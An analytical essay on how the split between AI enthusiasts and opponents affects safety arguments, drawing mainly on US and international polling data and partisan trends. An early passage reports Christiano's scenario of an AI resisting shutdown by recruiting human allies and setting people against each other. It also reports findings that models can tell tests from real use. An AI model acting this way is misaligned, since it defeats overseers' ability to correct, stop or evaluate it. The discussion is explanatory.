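# How the split between AI enthusiasts and AI opponents affects the reception of safety arguments

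## The two camps and the position that fits neither

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from its most capable systems. Its advocates publicly make a factual claim, that AI is, or will become, very powerful, and a policy claim, that governments and companies should therefore constrain it. Anyone who accepts both holds the safety position, but many people accept only one. Some advocates worry that few people in a public divided between AI enthusiasts and opponents are willing to hear the two claims together.

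Some safety arguments concern loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with help from over 100 independent experts, defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI, described such a scenario in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 and called the risk of an "AI takeover" within three years high. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports how Christiano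 thought a system might resist a shutdown. It could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another, until an ordinary person could not tell whether the AI, the government or the technology companies were responsible. If that is right, an off switch is least reliable when people most need it, so they have to set limits while the systems are still weak enough to control.

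The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the abilities such scenarios would require. It added that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release.

In a misuse argument, the danger comes from a person using a capable tool. AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. According to the same report, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The worry depends on the model being capable, since wrong laboratory instructions would be of little use to an attacker.

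Many arguments for restricting AI start instead from its failures. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, an essay by a self-described skeptic, lists current harms from AI, including invented court cases and faulty facial recognition. These harms are also reasons to constrain AI, but they don't depend on it being powerful. A more capable system would make fewer errors in recognizing faces, but it would also make a takeover or a weapons recipe more likely.

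### Two questions, four positions

Most of these views can be sorted by whether a person thinks AI is or will be very powerful and whether they want it constrained.

| | Wants AI constrained | Does not want AI constrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks AI is or will be very powerful** | Safety position | AI enthusiasts |
| **Thinks AI's power is overstated** | Skeptical opponents | The indifferent |

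AI enthusiasts expect large benefits from AI and oppose most limits on its development. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide to the dispute published by eNCA, names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI czar David Sacks as leading examples. They and their allies see AI's advance as inevitable and good for society, and they also make their fortunes from it.

Skeptical opponents doubt the industry's account of what AI can do and want it stopped, shrunk or kept out of daily life. Skepticism and opposition do not always go together. An AI skeptic thinks AI's abilities are overstated but may not care whether anyone regulates it, while an AI opponent wants less AI for any reason, including fear of its power. Writers on the subject do not keep to these definitions. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* uses "Skeptics" for religious and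 populist conservatives who fear that AI will displace workers and rebuild the economy around large technology companies. People with those fears do not think AI is weak, so they are closer to the safety position than to the skeptical opponents.

The indifferent think AI isn't very important and needs no special rules. They seldom appear in the debate. A commenter on *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong post, remarked that people who expect little from AI, good or bad, rarely bother to argue about it. The commenter could name only one person who arguably fit this group, the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to be enormously important eventually but thinks its near-term effects will fall short of what others predict.

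Enthusiasts and skeptical opponents disagree about what AI can do and what the law should do. Safety advocates agree with enthusiasts on the first question and with skeptical opponents on the second. This gives them common ground with both camps, but listeners in either camp can focus on the half of the argument that sounds wrong to them and ignore the rest.

AI experts seem to divide differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, like other software, and knows less of the safety literature. The other sees future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, closer to a new species, and prioritizes safety research and cautious deployment. In this survey, experts who expected powerful future AI also tended to want precautions. The worry about a divided public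 assumes that these two views do not go together among laypeople.

### Four hard cases

Anthropic sells the Claude models and also asks for binding rules on companies like itself, so its stated views put it in the safety position. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) recounts that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that strengthened transparency and whistleblower protections, while major industry players opposed the bill. But the grid covers only what a firm wants the law to do, and many people judge a firm by what it does in the meantime. The AFP guide lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the "doomers" and mentions that critics call his stance hypocritical. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post thought the companies' message, that AI is very risky and that they should build it fast, was easily the most confusing argument for the general public. The same commenter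 suggested adding a question about how hard the danger is to fix. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. On the commenter's reading, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agrees with him about how dangerous AI is but disagrees about whether anyone can make it safe in time.

Someone who campaigns for a pause holds the safety position and also opposes AI, at least the most advanced systems. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute and organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training such systems. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) divides safety advocates into those who want to race to superintelligence safely, because they think someone will build it anyway, and those who do not want to race at all. People from both groups, including Altman,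 Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. When Tegmark offered a 2025 statement against superintelligence to the heads of all the leading US AI companies, none of them signed. Unlike people who reject AI altogether, Tegmark still wants powerful AI tools that do science and cure diseases, and he expects binding safety standards to produce them.

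AI companies and campaigners are also not always on opposite sides. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces an interview in which he argues, as a private citizen, that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Several readers of Tegmark's post objected to being sorted into camps at all. One wanted global coordination but, in its absence, wanted a relatively responsible developer to keep working.

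A resident who fights a data center is harder to place in either camp. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by the director of the Higher Ground Institute, treats these fights as the point where left-wing and right-wing populists unite against the technology industry. An earlier edition, from September 2026, ties the opposition to electricity prices and utility bills, and reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose a facility near them. A resident with a rising power bill may think AI is useless, expect it to take a daughter's job, or have no opinion about it. The resident is asking for a limit on a building, and wins if the developer moves the project to the next county, even though the AI is unchanged. Some populists doubt that data center fights should be tied to AI regulation.

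The remaining case is a researcher who thinks AI will transform society, but slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they meant something like electricity or the internet. They expected the large economic and social effects to take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and organizations then have to adopt them. They rejected drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, and preferred resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks. On the grid, they answer yes on power, though with a long delay, and yes to some constraints but no to the ones safety advocates most want. Tran groups them with the skeptics and describes that camp's agenda as bias audits, consumer protection and antitrust enforcement.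 An enthusiast would hardly support that agenda, and a safety advocate might find it irrelevant.

Power and constraint are therefore matters of degree, and "constrained" covers demands as different as an audit and a ban. The grid is still useful because the worry about a divided public is about these two questions.

### Other maps of the dispute

Kapoor and Narayanan have since drawn their own grid with the researcher Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The vertical axis, much like the question about power, is whether a person takes AI's transformative potential seriously. They changed the horizontal axis to whether a person takes bottlenecks seriously, meaning the laws, habits and organizations that slow AI's effects on society.

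Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in the corner for people who see the potential and ignore the bottlenecks. They also put some of the industry's strongest critics there, because those critics rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities to keep society safe. Enthusiasts and much of the safety movement thus share a corner, although they want opposite laws. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology molded to fit them. The three researchers place themselves with those who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. In medicine, for example, a believer in superintelligence expects it to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and a critic replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply and then ask how to make the trials faster.

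They also think too few people hold their position. They write that a "sparsity of thinking" there has led to polarization between those who take the technology seriously and those who take the bottlenecks seriously. In their account the shortage caused the division, whereas the worry about safety arguments is that the shortage results from the division.

The 2023 LessWrong post divided the expert debate into three sides. Boosters fear that overregulation will stop AI from saving the world, doomers fear that AI will end it, and realists fear what powerful people and companies will do with AI. These sides roughly match the grid's enthusiasts, safety position and skeptical opponents, though the post's realists also include people who worry mainly about China. The post also describes alliances between the sides. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, realists and boosters agree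 that worrying about human extinction is a distraction, and boosters and doomers agree that progress is extremely fast.

The post's example was the 2023 Munk Debate, in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. LeCun stressed AI's benefits and saw its problems as technical ones that engineers would solve, while Mitchell doubted that AI could become such a threat in the near term and pointed to job losses and disinformation. The two appeared as one team, though they disagreed about most things except the motion.

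Realists and doomers had quarreled in public a few months earlier. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism of the letter calling for a pause came from researchers who were also working to reduce AI's harms to society. Those researchers thought the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected the harm the industry was already doing.

Gage's guide distinguishes six factions in US politics: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Tech Right fits the enthusiasts' place on the grid, and at least four of the others want some kind of limit. The grid does not fully capture the AI Populists, who can be open to the technology and still object to the people who control it. Gage writes that every other faction answers the question "what is AI?", while this one asks "who has power?" The earlier edition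 also shows that the factions understand the word "safety" differently. It means preventing extinction to the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics and protecting children to the MAGA movement. The Tech Right hears it as a disguise for regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain.

### The squeeze claim and its rival

The worry about safety arguments has a definite form, the squeeze claim, which consists of four premises:

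1. The public has split into two camps, one for AI and one against it.
2. People judge safety arguments by the camp they seem to come from.
3. Each camp assigns the safety position to the other side.
4. Safety advocacy and regulation suffer as a result.

Much of the evidence for a split comes from people who argue about AI for a living. AFP's guide, for example, sorts executives, investors, scientists and large companies into "warring camps -- and a cautious middle". The public could be far less divided. Public disagreement about AI also isn't enough to show polarization, which means that opinion has gathered into two distant groups with few people between them.

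If, for example, 60 percent of people think AI will be very powerful and 70 percent want it constrained, at least 30 percent must hold both beliefs, because the two groups add up to 130 percent of the public. In general, if the shares are *p* and *q* percent, the overlap is at least *p* + *q* − 100. The premise that few people hold both beliefs can therefore be true only if the two shares add up to not much more than 100. The overlap is an upper limit on the share who hold the safety position, since a person may believe in AI's power and want limits only because of electricity bills.

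The claim that people judge an argument by its apparent source is psychological, and it could be true even of a public with no camps. Advocates have given testimony for the premise that each camp disowns the safety position. Tegmark reports that most people he meets, including top decision-makers, assume that one is either for AI or against it, and that they ask him whether he is "a boomer or a doomer". This is one campaigner's impression, though he has had many such conversations. The Tech Right's usual charge, as AFP describes it, fits the premise less well than it first appears. Andreessen's allies accuse the doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. The charge is hostile, but it places safety advocates in a competing part of the industry rather than among the people who want AI gone.

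Tran comes closest to arguing that the split damages regulation, claiming that divisions between safety advocates and skeptics have often stalled concrete rules and left those who want speed with little opposition. But that division is among people who want constraint, not between AI enthusiasts and opponents. Regulation can also fail because of lobbying or a hostile White House, so a weak law alone does not show that the split weakened it.

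The rival claim is that most of the public already holds the safety position but lacks organizations and spokespeople to represent it. Sanders and Schneier (2026) come close to this claim in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, where they write that few leaders are taking a strong stand on AI, although they also see a political divide. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to the campaign group ControlAI, whose team of three persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. If three people can do that, a shortage of staff looks like a real constraint. However, the post also argues that talk of extinction is the wrong way to build pressure from ordinary voters, so by its account the message is part of the problem.

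AI safety has many prominent advocates. *AI discourse analyzed*, a study of about 740 influential Twitter accounts, used AI to summarize the views in their posts and sorted the accounts into five groups. Two of these, a "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and the people who see a high probability of catastrophe, focus mainly on safety. But AFP observes that most of the people who warn about AI come from AI companies, universities or both. Public First Action, the main political group on the safety side, had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, by September 2026.

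The two claims imply different remedies. If listeners sort every speaker into a camp, hiring more spokespeople of the same kind will do little, but if the public already agrees, more organizers should help turn that agreement into votes and laws. Both claims can be true, because people who hear about AI's dangers mainly from those who build it have reason to distrust the warning whether or not the country has split over AI.

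## Whether public opinion on AI has split in two

The first premise of the squeeze claim is that the public has split into two camps over AI. People made a similar claim about the American "culture wars" of the 1990s. Warren Rudman, a retired US senator, looked at the growing partisanship in Congress in 1995 and concluded that the country was polarizing too. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, checked this idea against twenty years of survey data on issues such as race, crime and abortion, and found little support for it. They defined polarization by how far people disagree, leaving aside how rudely they do it, and measured it in four ways:

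- Spread: how far apart opinions are. The measure is the variance, or the average squared distance from the mean: s² = Σ(x − m)²/N, where x is one person's answer, m is the mean answer and N is the number of people.
- Two peaks: whether people cluster around two positions with few in between. The measure is kurtosis, k = Σ(x − m)⁴/(N·s⁴) − 3. It is zero for a bell curve, positive when most people agree, and close to −2 when they form two separate groups.
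- Links between opinions: whether a person's answer to one question helps predict their answer to another. The measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when the answers are unrelated and near 1 when they rise and fall together.
- Links between opinion and group: whether opinion follows party, age, religion or some other identity.

DiMaggio and colleagues illustrated why links between issues matter by imagining a public in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue, chosen by coin flip. Opinion on each issue would be spread as widely as possible, with two sharp peaks. Yet nobody could organize more than a single-issue campaign, since people who agreed on one issue would be split at random on the rest. DiMaggio and colleagues also thought conflict between two groups was likely only when the groups differ substantially and each is fairly united, because an advocate can't easily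 speak for a group whose members disagree.

Abortion was the only issue on which opinions spread further apart, clustered more around two peaks and became more closely linked from one question to another. The variance on the abortion scale rose from 5.19 in 1977 to 5.96 in 1994. *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, an update by Evans, again found little general polarization since the early 1970s. *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization* (2001) disputes even the abortion result, because the method treats ranked answers as evenly spaced numbers. The same objection applies to any such calculation about opinion on AI.

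### American opinion in 2026

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) gathered five recent US surveys for Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, meaning the pollsters chose people at random instead of letting them sign up.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, about how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

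The other four pollsters asked different questions:

- Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults on May 4–11. They also offered a middle answer, and 9 percent gave the positive one.
- Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults on March 19–23 and asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Harm led by 55 percent to 34 percent.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19 about AI's impact on the US over the next ten years.
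- Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9–13 for ABC News and The Washington Post. In that survey 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good".

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most useful question for finding camps, because it offered five answers from "very positive" to "very negative". Of the respondents, 8 percent expected a very positive impact, 10 percent a somewhat positive one, 35 percent an equal mix, 18 percent a somewhat negative one and 21 percent a very negative one. Another 8 percent were not sure. The mixed answer was the most common, and no group of enthusiasts was comparable in size to the "very negative" group. There may be a second, lower peak at "very negative", but its 3-point lead over "somewhat negative" is within the survey's margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the peak is real, the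 two largest groups are people who are firmly against AI and people with mixed feelings.

Opinion on pace and regulation is lopsided too. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on September 24–28 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the US, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. That is close to what safety advocates ask for, although respondents may have had something more ordinary in mind, such as a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much.

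### Concern rose without dividing the public

Americans may still have been less divided a few years ago than they are now. Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, which makes it possible to check this. If "more concerned" counts as −1, "equally concerned and excited" as 0 and "more excited" as +1, the 2021 shares of 37, 45 and 18 percent give a mean of (18 − 37)/100 = −0.19. The 55 percent who did not choose the middle answer each have a squared score of 1, so the variance was 0.55 − 0.19² = 0.51.

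The 2026 responses have a mean of −0.44 and a variance of 0.43, excluding the 1 percent of respondents who gave no answer, as DiMaggio and colleagues excluded "don't know" answers. A public split evenly between the two ends would have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of −2. The table shows the same calculation for the yearly shares in Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

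| Year | More concerned (%) | Both equally (%) | More excited (%) | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 0.51 | −1.03 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 0.48 | −0.91 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 0.46 | −0.64 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 0.45 | −0.61 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 0.43 | −0.51 |
| Even split | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

Public opinion moved toward concern without splitting in two. The variance fell and the kurtosis moved away from −2. A split should have enlarged both the excited and concerned groups at the expense of the middle. Instead, only the concerned group grew, while the middle shrank by 8 points and the excited group halved.

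Nearly all of the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing was similar outside the US. Ipsos (2026), which runs a separate yearly survey in 32 countries, describes a sudden shift in attitudes between 2022 and 2023 and little change since.

There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. In 2021 Pew introduced its question with a short definition that mentioned recognizing speech or pictures, which may have made AI sound harmless. But the share of concerned people hardly changed when Pew dropped the definition in 2022, so the wording probably does not explain the later jump. The even spacing of −1, 0 and +1 is also arbitrary, but the variance still falls between 2021 and 2026 unless "more concerned" is more than three times as far from the middle as "more excited" is.

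Pew's three answer choices do not measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and furious by 2026 would give the same answer both times, so opinion in the concerned group could have hardened without any change in the table. Annenberg distinguishes "somewhat" from "very" negative, and the share choosing "very negative" was 22 percent in February and March and 21 percent in June and July. But four months is too short to rule out a slower hardening.

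### How questions can create or hide a split

The World Values Survey asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity and offers no middle answer. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed the responses of 40,960 people in 24 countries. Of those who chose a side, 19,389 were favorable and 14,414 unfavorable, or about 57 percent to 43. If the two answers count as +1 and −1, the variance is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Most of this apparent split comes from the question itself, because people with mixed feelings must choose a side. DiMaggio and colleagues warned against comparing the variance of questions with different ranges of answers for much the same reason.

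Some people choose a middle answer because their views are balanced, and others because they would rather not think about the question. The 37 percent in the middle of Pew's survey may therefore include some who lean one way. Quinnipiac's respondents mostly took a side, and a third of them expected AI to do more good than harm. This suggests that optimists are a much larger group than Pew's 9 percent.

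Most of these optimists are not AI enthusiasts, because enthusiasts also oppose most limits on AI. If only 8 percent of adults think the government has regulated AI too much, at least three-quarters of the optimists do not think so. Some of them may belong to the 22 percent who are satisfied with current regulation and would resist more. But these two groups total 30 percent of adults, and they include people who expect AI to do harm.

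Wording also affects international comparisons. Pew and Gallup each published a 37-country survey in September 2026, five days apart. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement in Pew's survey, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. In an earlier Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 percent of people were mainly concerned and 16 percent were mainly excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

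Gallup's results, by contrast, were mostly positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a person can feel hopeful about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also notes high levels of worry in Western countries, which fits Pew's finding. American opinion is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the world. Americans were the third most pessimistic nation about jobs in Pew's survey, with 71 percent expecting fewer jobs, according to *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026).

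Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their members can differ from the general public. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3 percent did. Opt-in polls are cheap and common, so a surprising result about AI may reflect how the pollster found its respondents.

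### Whether opinions about AI form a package

Answers to each question about AI can cluster around a single position even as the public begins to split into two camps, if people's opinions on different questions are correlated. There is some evidence that they are. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of military AI, found that people's views on it are largely an extension of their views on AI in general, although they were more critical of fully autonomous weapons that kill. The study calls this result a "conditionally permissive consensus".

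Fears about AI also seem to go together. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of political persuasion, asked 1,800 people in the UK how much they agreed with four statements about widespread job losses, losing control over our lives, accidental escalation in war, and existential threats from unchecked AI development. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average rating was 5.07, about one point above the midpoint. Cronbach's alpha was 0.81, which for four questions implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two answers.

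People in this sample who worried about job losses also tended to worry about extinction, although commentators often assign these worries to different camps. But agreeing with any of the four statements meant expressing alarm, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them would have raised the alpha.

Other results suggest that people's views of AI depend on the issue. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent a negative one. In the summer survey, 6 percent expected a positive effect on personal privacy and 69 percent a negative one. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same.

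*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) makes a similar point with data from 29 countries. Roughly six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57 percent were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation. A single question about whether someone likes AI misses these differences. Bautista and colleagues also found that over 93 percent of the variation in attitudes was between people in the same country.

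Views on AI could still divide along group lines. Flanders and Nungsari tested this by sorting respondents into eleven profiles based on values and social position, not on views about AI. The favorable share ranged only from 49 to 62 percent across profiles, and most of the disagreement was within them. If AI opinion followed a wider worldview, some profiles should have been strongly favorable and others strongly hostile. The best predictor of a favorable view was general optimism about science and technology.

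American age groups differ more. In the Annenberg survey, 47 percent of adults under 30 expected a negative impact and 11 percent expected a positive one. Among those over 65, 30 percent expected a negative impact and 21 percent a positive one. But the older group was still more negative than positive, and about a third of each group expected an equal mix, so the two groups are far from united on opposite sides. Party has recently begun to matter more, and Democrats are now more worried than Republicans.

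Political scientists would expect this looser pattern. Flanders and Nungsari cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that ordinary people's opinions fit together less neatly than those of political elites. They add that opinions tend to become more coherent when parties compete over an issue or prominent figures keep telling people which side to take. So although the public isn't divided into camps in 2026, it may become so later.

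### People who use AI and dislike it

If the public has divided over AI, people who use it might be on one side and people who refuse to use it on the other. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults in a February 2026 Pew survey had used an AI chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and 16 percent a positive one. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 31 percent expecting a negative effect and 23 percent a positive one. These totals do not show whether chatbot users overlap with those who expected a negative effect on society, since 49 and 40 add up to less than 100.

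*MIT Technology Review Examines Public's Love-Hate Relationship With AI* (2026) summarizes an article in that magazine which argued that many people resent companies for pushing AI into every part of life more than they resent the technology. The magazine also noted that attitudes are more negative where adoption is higher, and that richer countries tend to be more pessimistic. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because within the US the people who use AI most are the least negative about it.

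Annenberg's survey results imply that about seven in ten of the Americans who expected AI to harm the country had used it in the past month. About 21 percent of respondents had not used AI in that month, 45 percent had used it once to a few times, and 34 percent had used it many times or almost every day. Among non-users, 54 percent expected a negative impact, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. Multiplying each group's size by its negative share gives about 11, 18 and 10 percent of all adults, which adds up to the survey's total of 39 percent.

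Some of this use may be unwilling. Annenberg asked how often people "use or interact with" AI, which could include reading an AI summary above search results or using a program that an employer requires. Heavy use is hard to explain that way, but heavy users don't form a pro-AI camp either. Among them, 29 percent expected a positive impact and 29 percent a negative one, and 63 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71 percent of non-users. Heavy users may like AI more because they use it, or use it because they already liked it, but either way their support for more regulation is not much lower than that of non-users.

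Excitement and worry about AI also coexist among young people. Ipsos found that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI, at 52 percent on average across the 32 countries surveyed, and also the most likely to be excited, at 56 percent. At least 8 percent must therefore have been both, and the share could be far higher.

### How many people hold the safety position

Pollsters have often asked about limits on AI, and their results show that a majority of Americans want more of them. They have asked much less about AI's power, the other half of the safety position. Quinnipiac came closest in September 2026, when it asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent were somewhat concerned.

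Roser takes this to mean that 73 percent believe there is such a risk. That may be too strong, because someone who thinks the chance is tiny could still be somewhat concerned, and the question itself suggests the risk to respondents. Pew's finding that 71 percent expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years is also ambiguous, because a skeptic may expect employers to replace workers with software that does the work badly.

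None of these surveys reports how many respondents both believe AI is or will be very powerful and want it limited. The UK study asked the same people several questions about risk, but none of its four statements was about limiting AI. The overlap can only be estimated from the separate totals, which allow a wide range.

In one survey, 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about survival, and in Annenberg's, 68 percent wanted more regulation. Between 41 and 68 percent of adults must therefore have held both views. If only the 38 percent who were very concerned count as believing in AI's power, the overlap is between 6 and 38 percent. Both ranges assume that the two surveys, taken three months apart, accurately measured the same public.

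Some people in the overlap may also want limits for other reasons, since respondents to the Annenberg surveys most expected AI to harm privacy, children's safety online and jobs. This weakens the rival claim that most of the public already holds the safety position, because a majority for regulation could include many people who would be indifferent to a safety advocate's reasons. A pollster could narrow the range by asking the same sample how capable they expect AI to become, whether they want limits on it, and why.

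## How concern about AI came to differ by party

By 2026, Americans' opinions about AI had begun to line up with their politics, though the public had not split into two camps. This alignment is called partisan sorting, and it can happen without polarization. In a public of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, for example, the number who worry about AI might go from 50 in each party to 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans over a few years. Half of the public still worries, but knowing someone's party is now enough to guess their opinion correctly four times in five.

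Polarization can also happen without sorting. If all 200 people start out with mixed feelings, and half of each party then turns against AI while the other half becomes enthusiastic, the public is polarized but both parties still have the same mix of views.

A simple measure of sorting is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between the parties rather than within them. When a fraction *p* of people worry, the variance of their yes-or-no answers is *p*(1 − *p*). With two parties of equal size, the variance between them is the square of half the gap between the fractions who worry in each party. In the sorting example, *p* is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The gap is 0.6, so the variance between the parties is 0.3², or 0.09. Party therefore accounts for 0.09/0.25, or 36 percent, of the variation, up from zero.

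Sorting by party could hurt safety advocates even if the number of people worried about AI stays the same. If that worry becomes a Democratic opinion, Republicans may dismiss a safety argument because of who usually makes it.

### The parties trade places

Pew's yearly question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life gives the longest record. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties up to 2025, counting independents with the party they lean toward. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the Republican lead in concern in 2021 at about 15 points, and Roser gives the figures for June 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

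| Year | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | mid-40s | 37 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | 52 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 | 52 |

Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, concern about AI rose by roughly 15 points in both parties. After 2023 it rose 10 points among Democrats and fell 10 points among Republicans, so the national figure stayed at 52 percent.

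The Republicans' 13-point lead in 2023 was nevertheless larger than the Democrats' 7-point lead in 2026. If the parties are equal in size, party accounted for about 1.7 percent of the variation in 2023 and 0.5 percent in 2026, so opinion on this question was less divided by party in 2026. The 2026 gap is small but probably real, since with about 1,700 respondents in each party, chance alone would rarely produce a gap much above 4 points. Republicans have become the less worried party, but in both parties only about one person in ten was more excited than concerned.

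### Wider gaps on severe risks

The parties differ more when pollsters ask about catastrophe. The polling company YouGov asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

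In 2023, liberals and conservatives showed almost equal concern on this question, although Republicans showed much more concern than Democrats on Pew's. Republicans' extra concern may have been about something other than extinction, such as companies putting AI into everyday products, but this is a guess because neither question asked people for their reasons.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey on September 18–21, 2026. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than three times the size of the one Pew found. Unlike Pew's question, this one measures strong worry, and Democrats' worries seem to be more intense.

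The difference between the polls may mean less than it seems to. YouGov, unlike Pew, uses an opt-in panel. Comparing liberals with conservatives also tends to exaggerate a gap between parties, because it leaves out the many moderates in both. Some of the worry may not be specific to AI. In another YouGov survey, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned that any kind of technology would end the human race.

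Even so, these questions are closer to the safety position than Pew's question about daily life, and the parties differ more on them.

### Rules, trust and the race with China

Democrats and Republicans can differ in how much they worry about AI and still both want more regulation. In the February–March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, concluded that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue." Majorities in both parties do want more, but the 24-point gap between them is as large as the gap YouGov found on very serious risks.

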